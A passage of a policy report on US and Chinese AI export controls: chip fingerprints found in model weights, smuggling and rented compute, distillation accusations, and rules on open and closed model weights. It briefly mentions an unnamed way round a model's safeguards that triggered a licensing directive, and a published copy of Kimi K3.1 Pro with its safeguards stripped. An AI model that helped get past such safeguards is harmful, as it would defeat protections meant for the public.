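| Chips | Cores | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H800, H200) | 132 | 270,336 |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | 148 | 303,104 |
| Blackwell GB200 and GB300 | 152 | 311,296 |

The same seed therefore produces three different arrangements, one for each group. The method can't distinguish chips within a group, such as a B200 from a B300, or an H800 that Nvidia sold legally from an H100 that it could not legally sell.

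Training changes most of the starting values, but some survive. A model has a row of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and developers reserve some tokens that never occur in the training text. Training hardly affects those rows, so they can reach the published file unchanged. Other weights change but still faintly resemble their starting values. *SeedPrints* (2025) supports this part of the method with a different kind of evidence. Its experiments showed that a model's random starting values give it slight biases toward certain tokens, and that these biases remain measurable throughout training.

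DePue then searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. For each one, he computed the starting values it would have produced and compared them with the published weights. He tested the best candidates again on weights he had kept out of the search.

### How strong the match is

With so many attempts, some combinations will match well by luck. Statisticians measure such matches in standard deviations (sigma) above the average. In N random tries, the best lucky result is about

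√(2 ln N) = √(2 × ln(6 × 10¹²)) ≈ 7.7 sigma.

Unemployment Labs estimates that chance alone could produce a result of at most about 8 sigma. For the six models that match Blackwell, the strongest evidence for each ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and the weakest single test reached 20 sigma.

Values this large are possible because even a weak correlation can be distinguished from chance when it is measured over many weights. If n weights have a correlation of ρ with their starting values, the match is about ρ√n sigma above chance. A correlation of 0.05 across a million weights would give 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 sigma.

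| Developer | Latest earlier model that matches Hopper | Models that match Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 (December 2024) | V4-Flash (B200/B300) and V4-Pro (GB200/GB300), April 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Kimi K3, July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 (both GB200/GB300) |
| MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up | M2.7 (April 2026) | M3, June 2026 (B200/B300) |
| Ant Group, the owner of Alipay | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | Ling-3.1-flash, October 2026 (GB200/GB300) |

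Kimi K2.7-Code, which Moonshot released six weeks before K3, seems to date from the changeover. It consists mostly of the older Hopper weights, with a small part that matches the B200 or B300.

DePue also ran ordinary PyTorch on real chips. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving starting values of DeepSeek-V3, but a B300 did not. For V4-Flash, the B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit, and the H100 failed. Of the remaining 24 rows, 16 correlated strongly with the prediction, and training had partly altered the other eight. Changing the seed by one eliminated the match. For Kimi K3, a rented GB200 reproduced all 13 surviving rows.

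The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already named their chips. One was Nemotron-3 Ultra, which Nvidia trained partly on GB200s. That result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 12%, so the physical tests are better evidence.

AMD's MI300X chip could in principle produce the same pattern. It normally has 304 active cores, but DePue reproduced both Blackwell layouts by limiting one to 148 or 152. He could rule out AMD for V4-Flash because Nvidia and AMD chips round some calculations differently. Of the 377 surviving values on which the two makes differed, 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He considers AMD very unlikely for the other five models, since a developer would have had to switch off half of every chip in the same unusual way. The MI300X also needs an American licence for export to China, so models trained on it would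 still depend on restricted hardware.

Outside checking is incomplete. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he hasn't named the researchers. As of mid-November, the public code covered five sets of weights but not V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1 Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. Repeating the V4-Flash test takes only the published weights, the seed and one rented B300, so an error in that test would probably be found quickly.

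### What a fingerprint leaves open

The fingerprint identifies the chip that generated the starting weights, and a developer could move those weights to other chips before training. Laboratories usually generate the weights as the first step of the training job, on the same machines, so Blackwell training is the most likely explanation. This is still an inference, as Unemployment Labs acknowledges. The six models may not come from six separate training runs, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same seed as K3 and is probably K3 with further training.

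A model's weights do not show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access to them. A Chinese company might have bought smuggled Blackwell chips or rented Blackwells in Malaysia. When these laboratories trained their models, many firms believed that renting was legal, although BIS now maintains that it never was, as The National Law Review explains. DePue does not conclude that anyone broke the law.

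Earlier allegations fill in some of these gaps but rest on weaker evidence. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report based on unnamed sources that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells. Kasanmascheff puts the number at about 2,000. According to the report, Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the chips in data centres in South-east Asia, and dealers then took the servers apart and smuggled them into China. Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of such "phantom data centers" (The Decoder, *DeepSeek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*). In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and used others in Thailand.

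The fingerprints are consistent with the allegation against Moonshot, since K3 matches the GB200 or GB300. They are only partly consistent with the smuggling reports about DeepSeek. The smugglers reportedly preferred small eight-chip servers, which fits V4-Flash's match with the B200 or B300. But Nvidia sells the GB200 mainly in racks of 72, so the chips used for V4-Pro may have come from a different source, such as a data centre abroad.

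This check requires open weights, so nobody outside ByteDance can run it on the company's closed Doubao models. ByteDance may have far more Blackwells than any laboratory in the study. Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report of about 36,000 going into a Malaysian site for ByteDance's use. Developers of open models who know the method can also avoid detection by overwriting the unused rows before release.

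Some strong Chinese models show no Blackwell pattern in their weights. The newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper, and DePue found no Nvidia pattern in Meituan's published weights, which is consistent with the company's account. Hopper chips also need an export licence, and Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by February 2026. The laboratories whose models match Hopper may be using H800s from before the 2023 rule, or smuggled or rented chips.

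### How many chips each model needed

DePue estimated the size of each training run with the same formula as for V3, assuming that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed for two to three months, or six to eight weeks for V4-Flash. The estimates also assume that the same chips generated the starting weights and did the training. For V3 the method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed. This match is a limited test of the method, because V3's disclosed figures themselves imply the 35%. Other laboratories may run their chips more or less efficiently.

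The best estimates run from 500 to 3,000 chips. The table sets them against the November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP. At about 36,000 TPP per B200, a 2,000-chip cluster has

2,000 × 36,000 = 72 million,

or six times the threshold. The last two columns count every chip as a B200, and the last shows how long the same run would take on the 333 chips that a data centre may rent out without a licence.

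| Model | Chips, best estimate | Chips, wider range | TPP relative to the threshold | Time on 333 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 3–4.5× | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 6–7.5× | 15–18 months |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 6–9× | 18 months |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 1.5–1.8× | 4 months |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 3.3–5× | 10 months |

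A laboratory that stays below the threshold could still train a small model in less than half a year. DeepSeek could repeat V3's main run on 757 H100s in just under five months. A model like K3 would take a year and a half, and closed models would have moved far ahead by then. Renting below the threshold at several data centres wouldn't help much, because a single run needs fast links between its chips, and the rule counts the chips in linked data centres together.

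The estimates are uncertain. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, gives the first published figures as 4,500 chips for K3, 3,000 for V4-Pro and about 12,000 for all five runs. DePue has since lowered them, and the best estimates now total between 6,600 and 9,250. At about $70,000 a chip, the five clusters would cost roughly half a billion dollars. This covers only the final runs, and DePue thinks the laboratories have probably spent billions on restricted chips in all.

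The evidence suggests that Chinese laboratories can't simply replace chips with ingenuity. Four of them moved to Blackwell within months of each other, despite the cost and legal risk. But the results don't show that they needed Blackwell specifically. One B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H100, so by that measure roughly 5,700 Hopper chips could have replaced 2,500 Blackwells. The laboratories need total compute, and newer chips supply more of it for the same money, space and electricity.

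### Chips smuggled into China and chips rented abroad

A few thousand chips per run is small compared with most estimates of how many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s in these figures. On that basis, the five training runs together would have used the equivalent of 2.5% to 3.5% of the middle estimate.

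Epoch AI's estimate blends the results of two methods. The first adds up alleged cases of chips leaving lawful supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of about 700,000.

Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that passed much of it to China. In the indictment, they explicitly allege that $510 million worth reached China. In the other case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI considers the missing 50,000 possibly diverted, but has low confidence that they reached China.

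The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of it, but allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Other evidence confirms that smuggling happens, but not how much. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that tracks illicit trade, documented 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million, which it considers almost certainly an undercount.

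Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both, along with domestic and imported chips, and concludes that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Smuggled chips would account for about three percentage points of the difference, and rented ones could account for most of the rest.

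With the higher share, the controls should delay China by less. Even if American companies used every chip outside China's one-eighth share, the ratio r would be 7, compared with the 20 implied by a 5% share. With the leaders' effective compute growing 15-fold a year, China would be just under nine months behind instead of 13. That is within the range of measured lags, so leaks in the controls may explain much of why Chinese models trail by less than the official chip figures suggest.

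China's domestic production of AI chips is still small. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith, who favours strict controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is about 1% to 2% of the US figure, broadly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate of less than 4% of Nvidia's output.

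### The gap in training compute and the role of distillation

Individual training runs differ more than national totals. DePue's estimate for K3 implies about 180,000 chip-days, or at a B200's speed

180,000 × 86,400 seconds × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

K3's figure is close to that of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and about a fortieth of that of xAI's Grok 4, which came out a year before K3. The comparison is rough because K3's figure excludes later training.

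Spending estimates support the same conclusion. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Bank of America's estimate for China was higher, at $98 billion. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026. Chan told Congress that Alibaba, by comparison, planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years.

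With a fortieth of the compute, K3 would normally be well over a year behind the closed frontier, but it came within a few months of it on general tests. Better data and methods explain some of this smaller gap, and American officials think distillation explains a great deal of it. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of these companies' AI development and consider DeepSeek's $5.6 million cost figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained this way.

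China's embassy in Washington rejected the accusations, and its spokesperson, Liu Chang, called them a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). The six companies didn't immediately comment.

Some details in the advisory don't fit the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, before either American model existed. The agencies may mean later updates under the same names. They also accuse Moonshot of training K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released that model only five weeks before K3's launch, so the data could have influenced only the last stages of training.

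Distillation could matter a great deal even then. It is most useful in the later stages of training, where a small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or write code. V3's final training took only 0.2% of its chip-hours. A laboratory that copies an American model's answers at this stage avoids much of the experimenting needed to produce good examples. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3, so distilled text can't replace the main run. Distillation therefore makes restricted chips more productive, but laboratories still need them.

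### Early effects of the November 2026 rule

The new limit on remote access targets a large part of China's supply. According to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, the Institute for Progress estimated in October that overseas data centres would provide 24% of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. About three-quarters of this rented capacity is in South-east Asia. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the limit's threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre there.

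Chinese companies reacted within days. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the training of Tencent's next models, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Alibaba warned that it might have to change some of its overseas data centre plans. Nvidia also said it was no longer shipping H200s to China, although the January 2026 rule allows such sales. Companies that could easily do without the chips would have little reason to warn shareholders about losing them, but the warnings are imperfect evidence because an executive may welcome an outside explanation for delays.

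Rental prices fell, as expected. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the cost of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, a drop of 7%. Data centres that had counted on Chinese customers were offering their spare capacity to American ones. The figures come from Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power, whose chief executive said prices had already begun to slip in October, before the rule. Renting a B300 still cost far more than the $4.55 an hour of a year earlier, so the market remained tight.

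The government followed the rule with enforcement, adding Megaspeed and six related companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its trade blacklist on 24 November. Malaysia told its data centres not to serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States because chips that stay in the country are never exported, according to analysts in The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Existing providers have until February 2027 to obtain licences, so most of the effect is still to come.

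As a rough estimate, if China has an eighth of the world's compute and loses the 24% of its compute that it rents, its share falls to 9.5%. If American companies take over those chips, r rises from 7 to about 9.5, and the delay lengthens from just under nine months to ten months. That loss is modest for China as a whole, but it would be heavy for laboratories that rent most of their chips.

Companies that only apply AI have noticed little effect from the chip restrictions. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology firm, told AFP few such companies train their own models, and those that do don't need the most powerful chips (The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*). In the same report, Bob Chen, a Shanghai investor, described the combined limits on chips and distillation as a short-term "total lockdown" for model developers.

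Those developers are turning to Chinese chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei hardware, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the company is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. If the companies publish the weights, outsiders could check them for Nvidia's patterns, but finding none would not rule out Nvidia chips. DePue found no signature in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which could mean that DeepSeek used Huawei chips, generated the starting weights with different software, or trained the model so thoroughly that no traces survived.

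## Laws, proposals and statements on open models

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS enforces, cover the sale of restricted chips and, since November 2026, their rental. They don't cover published model weights, even if the model was trained on restricted chips. In 2026 officials in both Washington and Beijing considered narrowing that gap.

### The exemption for published material

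The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) deliberately exclude published material. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the government's online copy of the section as of August 2026, unclassified technology and software fall outside the EAR once the public can get them "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting a file on a public website or handing it out at an open conference is enough. An American company that puts its weights on Hugging Face therefore needs no licence, even if the Chinese army downloads them.

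The wording covers passing a file on, not using it. Some recent licences for open models restrict large hosting firms, but anyone can still get the weights, so those models probably count as published. A developer that gave its weights only to approved researchers, and forbade them to share the files, probably couldn't rely on the exemption.

Two kinds of published file remain under export control: encryption software, unless its source code meets separate conditions, and files for making firearms, if someone posts them online in a form ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer. The firearm exception is the closer precedent for a dangerous model because the file is ready to use. It also shows that BIS could remove some weights from the exemption for published files by rewriting a regulation, though it would face a constitutional question. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach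 to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

Such a change would bind American publishers, but it would do little to stop laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou from posting their own weights, and those laboratories publish the best open models.

### Closed and open weights in the AI Diffusion Rule

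BIS first put export controls on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. BIS (2025) required a licence to export the weights of any closed model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and planned to refuse nearly all applications. It reasoned that weights are easy to copy, and that a terrorist group that obtained them once could keep the model's full abilities permanently. Companies based in 18 allied countries could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. The rule also covered closed weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, in AGORA, an archive of AI laws).

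BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because models trained with less compute were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, which would have made controls on them ineffective. It expected the next generation of models, trained above that threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

Open-weight models were exempt at any size. BIS gave several reasons:

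- It knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations.
- The best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better unpublished methods.
- Small research groups used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies used them for products such as translation software.
- Governments and independent researchers could examine an open model for risks.

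The agency judged that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now". It also allowed developers to train an open model a little further without making it subject to the controls. The guidelines for pre-approved data centres ended with a clause stating that nothing in them should prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, the rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This makes sense, since there is little point in controlling a model when anyone can download a better one. Which models were exempt depended on how one measured power.

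If BIS had compared models by ability, controls on a closed model would have lasted only until an open model matched it. By late 2026 that lag was about three months on one index and eight to ten months on private tests. If BIS had compared training compute, which it called a reasonable stand-in for performance, Kimi K3 would not have released any closed model from control, because it was trained with an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, about an eighth of the threshold.

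That figure also shows a weakness in the threshold. K3 performed nearly as well as the best closed models with far less compute than BIS associated with dangerous models. A threshold of 10²⁶ would not have covered K3 even without the exemption for open weights.

The rule's chip allowances had a similar problem. BIS set the allowances for pre-approved companies outside the allied countries to keep their clusters about twelve months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. But a country held twelve months behind in hardware could still have downloaded models that were three to ten months behind.

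MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* supported the framework but asked BIS to revise the compute allowances and the definition of controlled models in relation to open ones. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. It sells neither models nor chips, so money is a less likely explanation for its support than for most of the positions below.

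BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, but the control on weights stayed in the printed regulations until November 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* pointed out in July 2026 that officials could revive it without notice.

### The June 2026 directive on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In the Diffusion Rule, BIS deliberately placed no new restrictions on foreigners who used an American model through an app or a programming interface, and presented this access as the way for the whole world to benefit from the best models. Seventeen months later, the Commerce Department restricted that access.

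Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received a private letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or the more restricted Mythos 5. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* reported that the apparent trigger was a way round the model's safeguards, which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the administration. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

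A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions, according to the National Law Review. None of this appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

The government's power to do this is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) sets out the legal argument. BIS can tell a single company in confidence that it needs a licence for a particular export, and the letter took that form. But the letter cited a provision on military-intelligence users from a short list of countries, including China and Russia, and applied it to all foreign nationals everywhere.

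The larger problem is that using a model may not be an export. Handing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is released. A user of Fable 5 gets answers to questions but never sees the weights, design or source code. BIS had earlier decided that potential access to technology isn't a release and that cloud computing is a service outside its rules.

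The government could argue that distillation makes access nearly as good as release, because a rival can train a model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can, with a lot of work, reconstruct a program's source code from its executable version, yet the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner that version as an export of this kind. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, arguing in part that the model and its answers are information that the government may not restrict.

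The directive left American law stricter towards developers that kept their weights private than towards those that published them. If Anthropic had already posted Fable 5's weights on a public website, the exemption for published material would have applied and Anthropic would not have needed a licence. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 openly in the same month, and foreign customers could download it while Fable 5 was unavailable. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the best American models, so it was no substitute for Fable 5, but no government could cut off access to it.

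Foreign governments noticed the directive. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, the damage would reach American AI companies as well as their customers. The directive probably did more to promote open weights abroad than a Chinese campaign could have.

### The push against Chinese open-weight models

A month later, Washington's concern shifted to foreign models entering the US. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 replaced Fable 5 at the top of a website coding leaderboard within a day of its launch on 16 July 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Reporters wrote that the administration was considering restrictions on open models, including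 a ban on Chinese ones.

Export law is the wrong tool when a company in Ohio downloads weights from China, because the company is importing them. A better fit might be the 2019 executive order on information technology from foreign adversaries, which was designed for imports, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. But that order and the sanctions power rest on the same emergency statute, which protects "informational materials". A court would have to decide whether that term covers weights.

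A ban would also be hard to enforce. The weights are files that anyone can copy and rename, and a derivative model may show little sign of its origin. A government could fairly easily keep Chinese models out of its own offices and large regulated companies, but it would have to police downloads to stop a start-up or a hobbyist from using them.

By early December the push had not produced a general ban. In November, Meyers (2026) was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. A month later, Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* that anyone could download K3.1 Pro from Hugging Face, including a version with its safeguards removed. The government had instead acted on what goes into the models, through the September advisory on distillation and the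 November limit on rented chips.

### China's draft export list

The Chinese government also had doubts about open models. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to seize a "historic opportunity to encourage open-source", but he also warned about the technology in the same speech, according to The Wire China. Regulators led by the commerce ministry were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about tighter export controls, which might limit the transfer of weights and training data abroad. Trivium China says the government is balancing keeping its models competitive with limiting security risks and keeping control.

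On 16 October 2026 the ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through an open-source release or a paper would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

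Both countries thus exempt published models, but they treat new releases differently. Under American law, publishing a model removes it from export controls, so developers don't need permission first. The Chinese draft fully exempts only models that are already public, and even its simplified licensing requires an application. If the final list keeps that distinction, Beijing will have a power over new open releases that Washington lacks, and could approve small models while holding back large ones.

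According to *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk), companies already have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, although the list is still a draft. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could shut off the flow of open models but isn't doing so now. Consistent with that reading, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model so far, on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared.

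China has a commercial reason to leave the exemption in place. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares free models with Huawei's telecoms strategy, in which China gives away one part, sells everything around it and gains from customers' dependence. A country that runs Qwen may also buy Alibaba's cloud services and, in time, Chinese chips. But open weights create less dependence than telecoms equipment does. A customer can run them on Nvidia hardware in an American data centre and switch to another model next month, as OpenRouter and Vercel customers often do.

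### Companies that gain from open models

Most people who speak publicly about open models sell something whose value depends on policy toward those models. Their statements are useful as evidence mainly when they go against the speaker's interests or the speaker would lose something by being wrong.

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and 22 other companies published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models. The companies wanted the United States to build its own "strong, open ecosystem" and warned that premature limits would stifle competition or push innovation overseas (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). The signatories include chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software firms, security companies and venture funds. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) notes that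 none of them sells access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

All of these businesses gain when models are free. A cloud operator can rent out machines to run them, a software firm can build on them without paying per token, and a chipmaker can sell to thousands of hosts instead of a few laboratories. So the letter is weak evidence that restrictions would harm American innovation, though it does show how many established companies expect to lose from them. Usage data from Vercel's gateway better supports the letter's claim that innovation would move overseas. Open models handled 71% of the gateway's tokens in September, and a ban would force many of the developers using them to pay closed-model prices or move their work abroad.

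In early December, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 84 days further behind the closed frontier than K3.1 Pro. Supporters of restrictions can argue that customers would lose little because the United States could build good open models of its own, but for now that is untrue for the most capable models.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December that open models let all Americans build with AI, not only "a handful of companies", provided developers test them rigorously and add safeguards. He also argued that restricting American suppliers gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and set rival standards. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia released new open models the same day, and describes Hugging Face as an Nvidia property. Nvidia therefore has an interest in the models, the website that distributes them and the chips that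 run them.

Huang's argument about Huawei is still worth considering, because the 2007 controls did make Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more inventive. But Huawei still makes only a few per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia, so a protected market has so far produced a small competitor. Huang's argument gets stronger the longer the controls last.

Huang told the senators that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. A year earlier, Nvidia had responded to a report of smuggling by saying it had no evidence of the hidden data centres described. The admission runs against Nvidia's interest because it invites stricter enforcement and more questions about the company's own customers. That makes it good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much. However, Huang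 also had reason to sound candid, since the hearing concerned Nvidia's conduct.

### Developers of closed models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the opposite case in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, days after R1 had shaken the stock market. Amodei argued that DeepSeek-V3 was roughly as good as American models seven to ten months older, and that its lower cost was in line with the normal fall in prices. Amodei also argued that companies spend such savings on training smarter models, so a cheaper method makes each chip more valuable and the controls more important. Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips, and thought export controls could keep China from getting them.

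Critics at the time took R1 as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that most of DeepSeek's chips were legal when it bought them or were acquired before the government closed a gap in the controls, and that some were probably smuggled. That was an argument for fixing the gaps. Chip traces published in November 2026 support his factual claims, since they match V3 to Hopper chips and DeepSeek's next flagship to Blackwell. His forecast about millions of chips remains untested. K3 needed only a few thousand, but it followed the frontier rather than setting it.

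Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that slow its Chinese rivals, so its rejection in July 2026 of a ban on open-weight models is some evidence that its people think a ban unwise or unworkable. But Anthropic had another reason to fear giving the government more power over models, because its own had just been switched off by letter. The company also proposed safety tests for every sufficiently capable model. These would weigh more on developers that publish their models, because they can't correct a fault in copies that people have already downloaded.

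OpenAI took a harder line in its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, which called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled and urged the government to consider banning models produced in China. OpenAI stood to gain from such a ban, so its position is worth little as evidence. Five months later it published gpt-oss, giving American customers an alternative to Chinese models while keeping its own best models closed. The National Law Review notes that in June 2026 OpenAI reportedly agreed to let the government approve certain customers, which a publisher of open weights could not do.

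### Chinese developers on the shortage of chips

Chinese developers who complain about access to chips have less reason to exaggerate than either American camp, because saying publicly that the controls hurt gives Washington a reason to keep them and contradicts the official message that China can manage on its own.

In May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a shortage of compute had put China two years behind. He had a reason to stress the shortage, since a company that wants money for chips will describe a need for them. But he had made a similar point in July 2024, when DeepSeek had no outside investors to impress. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr then that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips.

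DeepSeek's engineers made the same point in their December 2025 technical report on DeepSeek-V3.2. They wrote that the model has narrower world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that they planned to use more. Developers usually play up their models' strengths in such papers, so a limitation they volunteer is believable.

Zhipu's decision to cap new sign-ups for its coding service was stronger evidence than any statement, because the company turned away paying customers.

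These statements show that developers feel most limited by chips, but not how far ahead the same laboratories would be without the controls. Liang's two-year figure is longer than any measured lag. It may describe the gap in research capacity, which isn't visible in published models when a laboratory can learn from American ones.

### Doubts about the controls

Analysts with no commercial stake also argue against the controls. An article in Lawfare calls them "a cautionary tale, not a template" for regulating models. It argues that the gap with China narrowed despite three years of escalating restrictions, until several Chinese laboratories were at or near the frontier. The policy may even have sped this up.

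This argument relies on the order of events, so it can't separate the effect of the controls from everything else that changed, and the narrowing itself depends on which years and tests one picks. Restricted chips also got past the controls for much of this time. The modest results therefore don't show what tighter controls would do, although critics can fairly ask whether tight controls are possible.

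The same article cites Chinese models' 61% share of tokens on OpenRouter. That share is a loss for American companies, but it is poor evidence of who has the most capable models.

Chatham House doubts the value of the controls as a bargaining chip but accepts that they limit compute. The sceptical article in Just Security doesn't call for dropping them. It defends controls on chipmaking machines, where they still impose real costs and delays, and controls used as leverage over the most critical supply chains. The serious disagreement is therefore much more about what the controls can achieve than about whether any should exist.

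### Choosing where to act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) starts from the premise that control over a model is lost once its weights are published, and concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. The US record suggests seven places where a government might try to apply them.

| Where a government can act | American measure | Position in early December 2026 |
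|---|---|---|
| Sale of advanced chips | Licence requirement since 2022 | In force |
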